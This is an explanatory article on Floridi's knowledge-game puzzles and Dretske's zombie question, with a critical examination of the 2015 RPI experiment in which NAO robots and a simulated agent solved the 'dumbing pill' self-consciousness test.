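# Robots and the wise-men puzzle: the 2015 test of self-consciousness

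## What is the wise-men puzzle, and what was it used to test in 2015?

In July 2015, a small humanoid robot at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, passed a test of self-consciousness derived from an old logic puzzle about hats. Selmer Bringsjord's group muted two of three NAO robots, then asked all three which pill they had received. The third robot answered "I don't know", detected that it had spoken, and corrected itself because it could now prove that it had not received the "dumbing pill", which takes away speech. *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness* (2015), by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, describes the experiment. Press coverage included The Independent's *A robot has passed a self-awareness test* and Engadget's *Cute Nao robot exhibits a moment of self-awareness* (2015).

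The pill puzzle comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* (2005). It is the last of four puzzles he devised, which he called the knowledge game, where agents must infer a state that someone has put them in. The first is the classic wise-men puzzle, in which people who cannot see their own hats work out their colour from what the others wear and say.

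### Three prisoners and five fezzes

In Floridi's telling, a guard shows three prisoners, A, B and C, five fezzes (brimless felt hats), three red and two blue. He blindfolds the prisoners, puts a red fez on each, hides the two blue ones and takes the blindfolds off. Each prisoner now sees the other two fezzes but not his own. Anyone who names his own colour correctly goes free, and anyone who gets it wrong or cheats dies. The guard asks A, who looks at the others and says he does not know. B, who has heard A, also looks at the others and says he does not know. C, who has heard both, answers at once that his fez is red.

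C is right, and he worked out his answer by elimination. With two colours and three heads there are eight combinations, and he can rule out every one in which he wears blue.

| A | B | C | What rules the combination out |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | red | nothing |
| red | red | blue | B's answer, taken together with A's |
| red | blue | red | nothing |
| red | blue | blue | A's answer |
| blue | red | red | nothing |
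| blue | red | blue | B's answer |
| blue | blue | red | nothing |
| blue | blue | blue | there are only two blue fezzes |

There are only two blue fezzes, so the all-blue row is ruled out before anyone speaks. A's "I don't know" rules out red-blue-blue, because if A had seen blue on both B and C, he would have known that his own fez was red. B's "I don't know" rules out blue-red-blue for the same reason.

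Ruling out red-red-blue takes one more step. Suppose B sees red on A and blue on C. From this alone, B can't tell which colour he is wearing. But if he were wearing blue, the combination would be red-blue-blue, which A's answer has already ruled out. So B would have concluded that his fez was red and said so. He did not, so red-red-blue is ruled out too. C wears red in all four remaining rows.

C did not need to see the other fezzes to work this out. Floridi points out that C could be blind, or that the three could stand in a queue facing a wall, with A at the back seeing two fezzes, B seeing one and C seeing only the wall. C would still be in the best position. B is the worst off, because he knows that his answer will free C but cannot use that knowledge to free himself.

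The guard can make the contest fair by questioning all three men at the same time. They all answer "no", which rules out every combination with two blue fezzes, since the man in red would have seen both and known his own colour. The guard asks again, and they all answer "no" again. This rules out every combination with one blue fez, because either man in red would have seen it, known from the first round that his own fez was not also blue, and named his colour. Only red-red-red is left, and all three can announce it. An eavesdropper also learns more this way, because the one-at-a-time version reveals only C's colour.

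### Common knowledge

All three prisoners know that there are only two blue fezzes, but the solution also depends on what they know about each other's knowledge. To cross out the row red-red-blue, C supposes that his own fez is blue and asks what B would then have thought. B would have had to ask what A would have said on seeing two blue fezzes. This reasoning works only if C knows that B knows that A knows how many blue fezzes there are.

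The guard shows the fezzes to all three prisoners at once, in one another's presence. This makes their numbers common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end, although C needs only three layers of this. If the guard had instead whispered the numbers to each prisoner alone, each would still know them, but B could not be sure that A did. As far as B could tell, A might have said "I don't know" while looking at two blue fezzes, unaware that there were only two. B could then not rule out red-blue-blue, and C could not draw any conclusion from B's answer that depended on B having ruled it out.

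The muddy-children puzzle has the same structure and makes the point clearer. In the version Fagin, Halpern and colleagues give in the *Introduction and Overview* to *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), several children have been playing, and *k* of them have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the others' foreheads but not his own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead", and then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if his own is muddy. The first *k* − 1 times, all the children say no. The *k*th time, the muddy ones say yes.

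If two or more children are muddy, every child can already see mud, so the father tells them something each of them knows. Yet without his announcement, no child could ever work out whether they are muddy themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only muddy children. Before the father speaks, Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and wouldn't know that anyone was muddy. After the announcement, she knows that Bob knows someone is muddy. So when he answers no to the first question, she can conclude that he sees mud on her. In general, with *k* muddy children, the children start with *k* − 1 nested layers of "everyone knows that" about the fact that someone is muddy, and they need *k* layers to solve the puzzle.

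Fagin and colleagues add that the children must also be truthful, observant and good at deduction, and must know this about one another. The same holds for the prisoners. If C suspected B of being slow, C could not rule out red-red-blue, because B might have said "I don't know" only because he had failed to think through what A said.

### History and earlier machine solutions

Nobody knows who invented the puzzle. In *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (2026), the logician Hans van Ditmarsch finds the earliest similar example in a footnote to an 1823 edition of Rabelais. The note describes a French parlour game in which players pinch one another's noses or chins and must not laugh. Two of them have secretly blackened their fingers with burnt cork, and each of the two victims thinks the group is laughing at the other. Van Ditmarsch admits that it is doubtful whether this counts as a puzzle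 about knowledge, and he found nothing similar between the 1830s and the 1930s.

The physicist Paul Dirac apparently told the puzzle to an audience in Japan in 1929, and it is known there as Dirac's Riddle. The earliest direct printed source of the twentieth century that van Ditmarsch knows of is Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations* of 1942, in which three Greek philosophers wake from a nap with painted faces. In 1953 the mathematician J. E. Littlewood described three laughing ladies with dirty faces in a railway carriage, and offered the solution as an example of genuine mathematics. A version with coloured caps had appeared by 1956 in a Dutch weekly. In it, four rowers sit in line and each sees only the caps in front of him, much as in Floridi's queue.

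From about 1980 the puzzle became a standard exercise in epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had already formalized it for a computer in *An Axiomatization of Knowledge and the Example of the Wise Man Puzzle* (1975). He used the version that gives the puzzle its name, in which a king paints white spots on the foreheads of his three wise men. McCarthy wrote the rules as axioms and gave a 134-step proof, in the language of a proof-checking program called FOL, that the third wise man knows his spot is white. To handle common knowledge, he added an extra person named FOOL, who knows something only if he also knows that everybody knows it.

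That proof assumed that the first two wise men could not tell their colours. McCarthy's *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* (1987), which goes back to work of the late 1970s, contains a computer-checked proof that has to establish their ignorance. Elgot-Drapkin's *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* (1991) objected that earlier formal treatments had ignored time. In the traditional story, the wisest man speaks up after a while because he has noticed that the others have had time to work out their colours and have not. The king does not question the men in turn.

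About a decade before the robot test, Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas presented a procedure that builds proofs for the generalised wise-men problem, in *Metareasoning for Multi-agent Epistemic Logics* (2005). A machine solving the hat puzzle in 2015 would therefore not have been new. Logicians have since refined the treatment. In *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge*, Benzmüller and Reiche (2022) used general-purpose theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by themselves, to solve the puzzle for four wise men. They modelled each "I don't know" as a public announcement that changes what the others know.

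Floridi had made the same point in 2005. He suggested replacing the prisoners with three networked computers and giving them lights from a set of three green, meaning "on", and two red, meaning "off". The computers could work out that all three were on. Someone who saw only a closed box and asked it about its own state would get the right answer, and might think the box was somehow aware of itself.

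### Consciousness, self-consciousness and zombies

The box's answer is no evidence that it is aware of itself. The computers get all their information from outside themselves, and so does C, who uses the number of fezzes, the colours the others wear and the answers they give. Floridi calls a state externally inferable if an agent can work it out by applying logic to information from its surroundings. C reaches a conclusion about himself, but none of his premises is about what he has done, thought or felt. The puzzle tests his understanding of what other people know.

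To say what a harder test would have to detect, Floridi separates several senses of "conscious". In the least demanding one, an agent is conscious if it is awake, or if it can take in its surroundings and deal with them. Robots can do the latter, and he sets this sense aside. Two others matter here:

- *Phenomenal consciousness* means that there is something it is like for the agent to be in a state. A toothache has a feel to the person who has it, over and above the damage to the tooth.
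- *Self-consciousness* is an agent's awareness of its own identity, and of its own thoughts and experiences as its own. The patient who reflects "I have been fretting about this tooth all morning" is self-conscious in this sense.

In philosophy, a *zombie* is an imagined being that acts like a human but has no feelings or self-awareness. A zombie with a rotten tooth would clutch its jaw, groan and call the dentist, but it would feel nothing and wouldn't be aware that the bad tooth was its own. Floridi's zombies are flesh and blood, unlike robots, and on average they cope with the world as well as people do.

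None of this affects how the fez puzzle is solved. A robot, a zombie and a human could be the three prisoners and win together, because each needs only to hear the answers and draw the inferences.

### From hats to pills

Floridi's fourth puzzle keeps the guard and the prisoners but replaces the fezzes with five tablets. Three are harmless, and two leave whoever swallows them unable to speak. The key prisoner is now A, who could not solve the hat game because he had to answer first. He again has no earlier answers to go on, and the rules don't allow him to use introspection to find out which kind of tablet he has taken. So he says that he does not know. He can then correct himself, because he could not have spoken if he had taken a dumbing tablet.

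"I don't know" gives a clue in both games, but in different ways. In the fez game, its meaning tells the others that A doesn't see two blue fezzes, which is of no use to A. In the tablet game, the meaning hardly matters, and Floridi notes that "Heaven knows" would work just as well. The clue is that A spoke, and A is the one who can use it.

Reports of the robots tended to conflate the wise-men puzzle with Floridi's pill test. CNN (2015) described the experiment as a variation on a puzzle called the King's Wise Men, and Engadget called it a simpler version of the same puzzle, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues call Floridi's test a "much-harder variant". The pill version is the easier deduction, because it has no layers of knowledge about knowledge and the step from "I spoke" to "I did not take the dumbing pill" is short. For Floridi, the hard part is arriving at "I spoke". *Did three Nao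 robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, said that besides well-known logic the robots needed "a rudimentary form of self-observation", meaning that they had to remember what they had said. Floridi also requires the agent that hears "I don't know" to recognise the speaker as itself.

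## Why did Floridi think a pill that removes speech could reveal self-consciousness?

Floridi devised the knowledge game to answer a question that the philosopher Fred Dretske asked in *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?* (2003). Dretske takes it for granted that you know you are not a zombie, and asks how you know it. It doesn't matter to him whether zombies could exist, because he uses them only to ask how anyone knows that they are conscious.

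### Dretske's question

Dretske argues that although you see and feel things and a zombie does not, you cannot learn this from the things you see. Suppose you open the fridge and see a bottle of beer. The bottle would have the same colour, shape and place on the shelf if a zombie had opened the fridge instead. By looking at it you can find out that there is beer in the fridge, but not that you are conscious of the beer, because your being conscious of it makes no difference to the bottle.

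Closing your eyes doesn't help, because the difference it makes is not one that you see. Dretske compares this to touch. You can feel the difference between smooth glass and sandpaper, but not between feeling glass and not feeling it. Noticing your own posture or tiredness doesn't help either, since a zombie also has limbs in certain positions and muscles that tire.

Pain looks more promising, since a pain that nobody feels hardly seems to be a pain. Anyone who has one must therefore be conscious. Dretske once found this convincing but changed his mind. To explain why, he invents the word "crock" for a rock that you are looking at. There could be no crocks if you were a zombie, so if you know that there is a crock in your garden, you know that you are conscious. But a crock looks exactly like a rock, so to know that it is a crock, you would already have to know that you were seeing it.

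He thinks pain works the same way. If you subtract your awareness of a toothache, what remains is what he calls protopain, which has every other property you notice in the toothache. A zombie could have protopain, which raises the question of how you know that what you have is pain.

Dretske agrees with most people that we know we are conscious by introspection, but he thinks the word only names whatever way we have of knowing our own minds, without explaining how it works. When he knows that there is beer in the fridge, he can point to the bottle and describe what made him recognise it. He finds nothing comparable when he looks inward. He has experiences of beer bottles, but no experiences of those experiences. He suspects that our certainty about being conscious may come from confusing what we are aware of with our awareness of it.

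The question is still open. Ramm (2024), in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*, starts from the same difficulty. When he tries to examine his awareness of a tree, he finds only the tree, but he seems to know directly that he is aware. He tries to reconcile the two using the idea, from the Indian school of Advaita Vedanta, that awareness is "self-luminous", which means roughly that it makes itself known.

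### From an explanation to a test

Floridi accepts that nothing in experience marks it as conscious, and he suspects that nobody can say how we actually know that we are not zombies. But he points out that Dretske also asks for something less demanding, a way we could know it. A test might provide one, since this need not be the way we ordinarily know.

Floridi's analogy is a good cook who knows that she is one. If asked how she knows, she may have no special experience to point to, but she could take a cookery exam and then answer that she had passed. Floridi concedes that few good cooks have learned they were good by taking an exam, so it doesn't explain how cooks normally know. But he says that a good exam, as well as separating good cooks from bad ones, shows the candidate what being a good cook involves. She sees this by cooking for the exam, even if her pasta turns out better than her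 puddings. He wants a test of consciousness that is informative in the same way.

The analogy fails in one respect, because an examiner can taste the pasta, but nobody can check separately whether an agent that passes a consciousness test is conscious. Floridi therefore has to show by argument that an agent without consciousness could not pass.

In the knowledge game, an experimenter puts each player into one of several possible states, which all the players know about, and then asks each player which state he is in. The players can use logic and whatever information the game makes available. They cannot introspect, run an internal diagnosis or use any other private access to their own condition, because the test would then assume the ability it is supposed to detect.

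The players in Floridi's game are humans, zombies or robots. His robots can act on their surroundings, change their own states without an outside prompt and learn from experience, but like zombies they have neither phenomenal consciousness nor self-consciousness. He then varies the game four times, adding a source of information each time, to look for a source that only a conscious player could use.

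| Game | Possible states | New source of information | Who can win, in Floridi's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezzes | wearing red or blue | the other players' hats and answers | humans, zombies and robots |
| Boots | wearing torturing or ordinary boots | the state itself | humans, zombies and robots |
| Drinks | deaf or not deaf | the guard's question | humans and zombies |
| Tablets | dumb or not dumb | the player's own answer | humans |

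### The torturing boots

Any agent that can reason wins the fez game, because all the information comes from outside the players. In the boots game, the guard shows the prisoners five pairs of boots that look identical, but three pairs crush the wearer's feet and two are ordinary. The guard puts a crushing pair on each prisoner and asks him which kind he is wearing. All three answer correctly at once, without needing to look at the others or hear their answers.

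Floridi calls this a bootstrapping state. Being in it gives the player an extra piece of information, the pressure on his feet, which is enough to identify the state.

Zombies and robots could win this game even though they feel no pain. A player only needs to register that something is crushing his feet and use that fact as a premise. A zombie can do this because it reacts to damage as a human does, and a robot could do it with a pressure sensor.

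The experimenter could choose a state that only living bodies can register, but Floridi thinks this would be like using a heartbeat as the test. The robot would lose because it lacked the equipment to play, so the result would show nothing about consciousness. The choice could just as easily favour machines, since a robot with a scanner might identify boots marked with barcodes when a human could not. Floridi therefore agrees with Dretske that sensations do not help us show that we are not zombies.

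### The deafening drink

In the drinks game, the guard offers five glasses, three of water and two of a drink that causes total deafness. He asks prisoner A aloud which one he drank. A can answer "water" straight away, because he would not have heard the question if he had taken the deafening drink.

Floridi calls this a self-answering question. A gets the answer from the fact that the question reached him, combined with what he knows about the drink. The wording doesn't contain the answer, unlike that of "How many were the four evangelists?" Nor does asking the question make the answer true, the way opening a fridge to see whether the light is on turns the light on. If the guard had handed him the same question in writing, A would have learned nothing from receiving it.

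He reasons that he has drunk either water or the deafening drink. If he had drunk the deafening drink, he would be deaf and could not have heard the question. He did hear it, so he drank water.

Floridi finds the same pattern in an old dispute about Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Hobbes and Gassendi objected that "I walk, therefore I am" would work just as well. Floridi sides with Descartes because "Are you thinking?" is self-answering, since nobody can take in the question without thinking. "Are you walking?" is not, because a person can take it in without walking.

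Zombies win the drinks game because Floridi assumes they understand language as well as humans do. He thought robots would lose. To win, a player has to consider what must be true for him to have received and understood the question, instead of treating it as an instruction to look something up. Floridi calls this ability reflection, and stresses that it is not introspection. He thought a machine would need human-level common sense and a real grasp of meaning to have it. Three robots working together would do no better than one, since the others' answers would not help.

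Floridi limited this claim to "current and foreseeable" machines, and he dismissed a robot with the right answer programmed in advance as a trick. In *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness* (2010), Bringsjord argued that AI based on logic could meet the challenge in the foreseeable future. Floridi's claim about robots is now out of date, because a present-day language model can work through the story of the deafening drink in ordinary English. He had allowed for this, saying that if artificial agents ever passed, their makers would have created zombies. The game with the tablets is therefore the only one of the four that could separate a conscious player from a capable machine.

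### The dumbing pill

In the tablet game, only prisoner A's performance counts. Floridi's argument follows A through these steps:

1. The guard asks A which kind of tablet he has taken.
2. A has no evidence either way, so he says that he does not know.
3. A hears himself speak and sees the guard react.
4. A reasons that if he had taken a dumbing tablet, he could not have said this.
5. He did say it, so he concludes that he has not taken a dumbing tablet.
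6. A corrects his first answer and says that his tablet was harmless.

The deduction in steps 4 and 5 is no harder than the one in the drinks game, so it would not stop a zombie. Floridi thinks a zombie would fail because it could not recognise the speaker as itself. A has to recognise that the same agent spoke, did not know the answer and swallowed the tablet, and that this agent is himself, the person the guard is questioning.

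Suppose a player says "I don't know" and hears the words, but does not realise that it spoke them. It can work out that the speaker has not taken a dumbing tablet, but it learns nothing about its own tablet and so does not correct itself. According to Floridi, a zombie is in this position. A zombie called Z can know that Z is in a certain state without knowing that it is Z or that the state is its own.

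The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) describes a similar mistake, in which someone looks at an old photograph of herself without realising who it is. She is aware of a person who happens to be herself, but not aware of that person as herself. Floridi thinks A could not win the tablet game with only the first kind of awareness.

The test can use any form of communication, provided that giving a report shows the reporter's state and that a player can use that fact only if he knows the report was his. Floridi says the tablets could paralyse the arms instead of removing speech, with the players able to reply only by raising their arms. A would signal that he didn't know, and then realise that he could not have done so with paralysed arms.

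Floridi's answer to Dretske is that you can know you are not a zombie by playing as A and winning, and can explain how you know by describing how you won. A zombie could go through some zombie equivalent of this process with the boots, but Floridi says it could not do so here, because it would not have been able to win. His answer therefore depends on his claim that zombies lose.

That claim is open to doubt, because Floridi lets zombies do something very similar in the drinks game. To win that game, A has to register that A received the question, and Floridi counts this among the steps a zombie can carry out. In the tablet game, A has to register that A gave the answer. Floridi does not explain why a zombie could keep track of the questions it receives but not the answers it gives. If a zombie knew that A had spoken, it could tell the guard that A had not taken a dumbing tablet, just as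 it could tell him that A had drunk water. It would not need to think of A as itself in either case.

The result also depends on how Floridi defines zombies. His zombies can lose because he only requires them to cope with their surroundings about as well as humans do on average. Philosophers often imagine zombies that behave exactly as humans would in every situation. Such a zombie would correct itself whenever a human would, so it would win.

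Floridi says that passing his test is sufficient but not necessary for showing that one is not a zombie. He compares it to a driving test, which a good driver may still fail. Young infants, chimpanzees and dolphins cannot play the game, although some animals that cannot play it recognise themselves in mirrors. Floridi is inconsistent about whether passing is necessary, because he also writes that agents who fail the tablet game lack self-consciousness. A tired person might know that he had just spoken but not notice what followed from it, and so fail the test despite being self-conscious.

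### From self-consciousness to feeling

Even if Floridi is right that only a self-conscious player can win as A, this doesn't fully answer Dretske, whose question was mainly about phenomenal consciousness. He wanted to know how you can tell that you really feel your toothache, which is different from knowing that you have just spoken.

Floridi argues that an agent with no phenomenal consciousness would have no self-consciousness. He also argues that an agent that wins the tablet game has self-consciousness, and concludes that it must have some phenomenal consciousness too. The conclusion follows from the premises, but as Floridi acknowledges, people may dispute the first one.

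To support it, he cites the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, who argued in 2004 that consciousness cannot occur without self-consciousness. This means that anything with feelings is self-conscious, but Floridi needs the converse, that anything self-conscious has feelings. The converse does not follow, just as "all dogs are mammals" does not imply that all mammals are dogs.

Floridi thinks that once we accept Kriegel's claim that feeling requires self-consciousness, it is much easier to defend the converse, that self-consciousness requires feeling. He argues that nobody could be aware of being a particular individual without knowing what it is like to be that individual. But this comes close to restating the converse claim. Someone who doubts that self-consciousness requires feeling will also doubt that an agent which can identify itself must know what it is like to be itself.

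Kriegel's half is controversial too. In *Constitutive Self-Consciousness*, Millière distinguishes being conscious of oneself from being conscious of one's own experience. He finds that philosophers who think consciousness always involves self-consciousness usually mean that we are conscious of our experiences. He argues that this claim either misleadingly restates what everyone already accepts about consciousness or goes further without enough support. The tablet game instead tests whether A knows that he himself spoke. So even if Kriegel's thesis is true, we may learn little from it about a player who wins.

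Kriegel distinguishes two forms of self-consciousness, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* explains with two sentences. "I am self-conscious of thinking that *p*" describes a separate mental state directed at the thought, while "I am self-consciously thinking that *p*" describes the way I have the thought and involves no second state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is the second form that may accompany all consciousness in Kriegel's theory. A's reasoning in the tablet game looks more like the first form, since he speaks and then forms a further thought about having spoken.

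Floridi assumes that a player must be self-conscious to win and that anything self-conscious is also phenomenally conscious, but he doesn't provide one definition of self-consciousness that supports both premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a simpler case for the second premise. It notes that self-consciousness is a form of consciousness, so nothing could be self-conscious without being conscious. If self-consciousness means a felt awareness of oneself, it does imply phenomenal consciousness, but a player may not need it to win, because the player might identify the speaker as itself without feeling anything. If self-consciousness instead means the ability to make this identification, the winner has it, but Floridi has not shown that it comes with any feeling.

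As a last resort, Floridi says that Dretske already accepts a link between the two kinds of consciousness. Dretske's paper offers little support for this. Dretske is willing to grant that we are necessarily conscious of our own pains, but says in a note that he is not endorsing the theory that a mental state is conscious because we are aware of it.

### A group of zombies can win

Floridi counted only A's performance because zombies could otherwise win by counting voices. Suppose that three zombies have all taken harmless tablets, and that each says "Heaven knows" when the guard questions them in turn, first A, then B, then C. They know that there are only three players, so after hearing three voices, C can work out that all three can speak, including itself. C can then give the correct answer without knowing which voice was its own. The zombies could also win by answering all at once and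 pooling what they had heard.

Floridi accepts that a group of zombies can pass in this way. He says it should be able to, but that this doesn't matter. One reason he gives is that a conscious person can be regarded as a system of parts, none of which is conscious. If zombies are like those parts, enough of them working together ought to play the game as well as the person does, but that would not make the group conscious.

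His other reason is that he was comparing a human in A's position with a single zombie in A's position. When A has to correct himself, he has heard only one voice, so he can't use C's method. Floridi adds that a whole group of zombies in A's place, with two more groups as B and C, would be stuck in the same way as a single zombie.

This defends the comparison that Floridi wanted to make, but it means that a correct answer is not enough to pass. A human playing as A and a zombie playing as C can both correctly say that they took a harmless tablet. To tell them apart, the guard has to know what each had heard and how each reached the answer. In *The Philosophy of Information: Ten Years Later* (2010), Floridi called the zombies' success a "slightly puzzling result". It is a particular problem for anyone testing a machine from the outside, because Floridi also says that an observer would see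 a conscious human and a group of zombies do equally well.

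## What did the robots actually do?

Bringsjord's group ran the tablet game once in a computer simulation and once with the three NAO robots, and both runs ended with the right answer. A group of zombies can also reach the right answer, so it matters how the winning agent, called R3, learned that it had spoken. In the simulation, the program added this fact to R3's knowledge. In the physical run, Bringsjord and colleagues report that the robot heard itself speak, but they do not explain how it recognised the voice as its own.

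Both runs go through the same five moments, which the group labels t1 to t5:

1. *Apprise*: the robots receive the rules of the game.
2. *Ingest*: each robot receives a pill.
3. *Inquire*: the tester asks about the pill.
4. *First answer*: R3 says "I don't know".
5. *Second answer*: R3 says that it did not receive the dumbing pill.

Both also use the same formal logic, the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus (DCEC*), which has symbols for knowledge, belief, obligation, action and time. Each robot stores what it knows as formulas, and a theorem prover tries to prove a further formula from them. The group had already used similar formulas to simulate a robot passing the mirror test.

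### The simulation

The first run took place in PAGI World (pronounced "pay-guy"), a simulator that the group's laboratory had built for testing AI programs. The name stands for Psychometric Artificial General Intelligence World. According to the RAIR Lab's *PAGI World* page, the lab wanted researchers to be able to use it to compare competing approaches to AI. The lab no longer maintains the software.

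PAGI World works like a two-dimensional video game with realistic physics. Its main character, PAGI Guy, has a body inside the game, but a separate program written by the researcher controls him. The program and the game exchange messages over a network connection. The program can push one of PAGI Guy's hands downwards, and if the hand touches something, the game sends back which sensor made contact and roughly how warm the object is. A person can also type text to PAGI Guy and read messages from him.

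In the pill test, three robots are in a room with five pills. PAGI Guy plays one of the robots, R3. Two of the pills are dumbing pills, which appear red on the screen so that a human observer can identify them, but the robots have no access to the colours. At t1 the robots receive the rules as formulas, including the effect of a dumbing pill.

At t2 a person drags a pill onto each robot. Bringsjord and colleagues say the person chose the pills at random, but they describe only a run in which PAGI Guy got a placebo.

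At t3 the person types this line into a text box, followed by a question mark:

`K(R3, t4, not(happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t2)))`

The line means "R3 knows at t4 that R3 did not take the dumbing pill at t2", with K standing for "knows". The question mark makes the program run the prover. This is a narrower task than answering "Which pill did you take?", because the line already contains the right answer and the prover only has to check whether it follows from what R3 knows. The query is only about R3, so the other two robots have nothing to answer.

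The prover fails because R3's stored formulas don't establish which pill it took. This failure advances the clock to t4 and makes PAGI Guy jump to signal a new message, "I don't know". It also causes the program to add a formula to R3's store recording that R3 itself said "I don't know" at t4.

R3 now has enough information for a proof, but the new formula does not restart the prover, so the person has to type the same query again. This time the prover succeeds, PAGI Guy jumps a second time, and a success message appears at t5.

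Bringsjord and colleagues describe the repeated query as a very slight departure from the solution Bringsjord published in 2010. It is a larger departure from Floridi's game, in which the guard asks once and A corrects himself unprompted. Floridi says that an agent fails if its report of ignorance "triggers no further reaction". On a strict reading, PAGI Guy failed, because his prover stayed idle until somebody asked again.

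### A formula in place of hearing

To solve the puzzle as Bringsjord set it out in 2010, R3 must say "I don't know", hear itself say it, and store what it heard in a form that the prover can use. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that a real robot might combine the sound with feedback from its own body, such as the vibration of an artificial larynx, to register that the speaker was either R3 or something that sounded very much like R3.

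None of this happened in PAGI World. Some versions of DCEC* have an operator for stating that an agent perceives something, but the version in the group's prover did not use it. Instead, the program added the formula meaning that R3 had spoken, as a stand-in for the result of successful hearing. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say that modelling perception in detail was not their focus.

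In the researchers' description, the failed proof leads directly to both the message on the screen and the new formula. The program recorded that R3 had spoken because it had reached the step at which R3 speaks, not because it had detected any speech. The formula is also in the first person, so R3 did not have to work out whose words they were. Floridi had thought a zombie could not take that step.

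Bringsjord and colleagues do not say what the program would have done if PAGI Guy had received a red pill. If the program had still added the same formula, the prover would have falsely concluded that R3 had not taken that pill. To avoid this error, the program would have needed a way to check whether R3's message had got through.

The paper also gives two different times for when R3 first speaks, t4 in the formula and t3 in the explanation of the formula. The difference doesn't matter, because both times are after the pill.

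### The run with the NAO robots

Business Insider's *The man who created the world's first self aware robot* dates the physical run to 9 July 2015. The group had programmed the three NAOs to consult a DCEC* prover and to interact with a human tester. Instead of giving them pills, the tester tapped sensors on their heads. Two of the robots were mute, but none had information about which two.

Gizmodo's *This Robot Just Passed a Rudimentary Self-awareness Test* reported that the researchers had silenced two robots by turning off their volume, and that the pat on the head was more for the benefit of viewers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness* instead said that the researchers had programmed two robots to keep silent. The volume explanation fits the paper better, since in the paper all three robots attempt to answer and two of them make no sound.

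The tester then asked aloud, "Which pill did you receive?" The question started each robot's prover, which tried to show that the robot knew it had not taken a dumbing pill. All three proofs failed, and all three robots tried to say "I don't know", but only R3 was audible. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, R3 heard itself, added this to its store of formulas and ran the prover again. The second proof succeeded, and R3 apologised and said that it had now proved that it had not received a dumbing pill.

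R3 retried the proof without a second question from the tester, so this run was closer to Floridi's game than the simulation was. R3 also heard an answer from only one robot, so it could not have won by counting voices, as a group of zombies could.

Reporters who watched the video described a robot that seemed to be thinking. Digital Trends' *Cute or creepy?* mentions a long silence before "I don't know", after which the robot raises its hand and corrects itself. Vice reported that it wobbled to its feet to give its first answer. Bringsjord and colleagues give no timings, so there is no way to tell whether the silence came from searching for a proof, processing the question or a programmed pause.

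In the version of the test that opens the paper, the tester warns that no answer is correct without a proof. R3's program did find a proof, but the robot's final sentence only mentions it without presenting it.

### From an English question to a formula

In the simulation, a person had to type the query in DCEC*. For the NAO robots, the group describes a program that turns "Which pill did you receive?" into the same formula. The formula refers to knowledge, swallowing and the dumbing pill, none of which the English question mentions. It also states a single possible answer, although the English is a "which" question.

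The program first labels each word's part of speech and works out how the words depend on one another grammatically. This lets it find the main verb, "receive", and the auxiliary, "did".

The program then has to choose the right sense of the verb, since a person can receive a parcel, a guest or a radio signal. It does this with the Adapted Lesk algorithm, which compares dictionary definitions. It then uses WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, to score how similar the chosen sense is to verbs of perceiving, knowing, saying, desiring, intending and being obliged, and to verbs of action. Because the algorithm sometimes picks the wrong sense, the program also checks the three most likely senses and takes the best score among them. It uses a weighted sum of the scores to build a rough draft of the formula.

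The draft does not yet say what the prover has to prove. To complete it, the program relies on what the robots know about the game and on two assumptions that the group supplied:

- A robot that receives a pill swallows it.
- The person asking wants to know what the robot knows at the moment when it answers.

The first assumption lets the program treat "receive" as "ingest". The second explains why the formula is about R3's knowledge at t4, when R3 answers, although the tester asks the question at t3. The program takes "you" to be the robot that is listening, and t2 to be the time when that robot swallowed the pill. It also works out that the answer must be either the dumbing pill or the placebo.

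Bringsjord and colleagues do not explain why the program then tests "R3 did not take the dumbing pill" rather than the opposite. A robot that tried to speak and heard nothing might reasonably conclude that it had taken the dumbing pill, but the prover was never given that conclusion to prove. The test was set up so that only the robot with the placebo could succeed.

It is also unclear how much of the language processing ran during the demonstration. The group describes the program as the technology "employed in our demonstration". But at the end of the paper it calls its robots, both virtual and physical, "a bit deficient" in language processing, and says its next step is to add the lab's language system. Both statements could be true if the program translated the tester's question but people wrote the rules of the game in DCEC* by hand. The next step would then be for the robots to learn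 the rules from English as well.

Bringsjord told The Christian Science Monitor that Floridi's challenge requires input in natural language and in real time. According to the paper, the robots met the test in real time, which apparently means that they answered a live tester. But Bringsjord told Business Insider that "real time" self-awareness had yet to be achieved. There he used the phrase to mean that a robot could deal with situations nobody had programmed it for and turn its conclusions into movement. He said that the algorithms for self-awareness were still separate from the robot's body.

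### How the two runs compare with Floridi's game

| | Floridi's game | PAGI World | NAO robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays | three prisoners, though only A's performance counts | three simulated robots, though the query concerns only R3 | three robots, all of which try to answer |
| What the pill is | a tablet that the prisoner swallows | an object that a person drops on the robot | a tap on the head, with two robots muted |
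| How the tester asks | aloud | by typing a formula | aloud, in English |
| How the agent learns that it spoke | A hears himself and sees the guard react | the program adds a formula saying so | R3 hears itself, by a method the group does not describe |
| Who triggers the second attempt | A | the person, by typing the query again | R3's own program |

Neither of the group's runs used anything like the guard's reaction. A robot that watched the tester for a reaction could have checked what it had heard, but it would still have had to work out which robot the tester was reacting to.

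### What the group did not report

The paper is short, taking up seven pages in the proceedings of RO-MAN 2015, a conference on how robots and people interact. Bringsjord and colleagues include a link to a video of the physical run, but they leave out several things that a reader would need in order to judge it:

- how many times they ran each demonstration, and how many of the runs failed
- how the NAO robots turned the tester's speech into text
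- how R3 detected its own speech and recognised the voice as its own
- what the muted robots' programs did after their first answers went unheard
- whether the group ran any control condition

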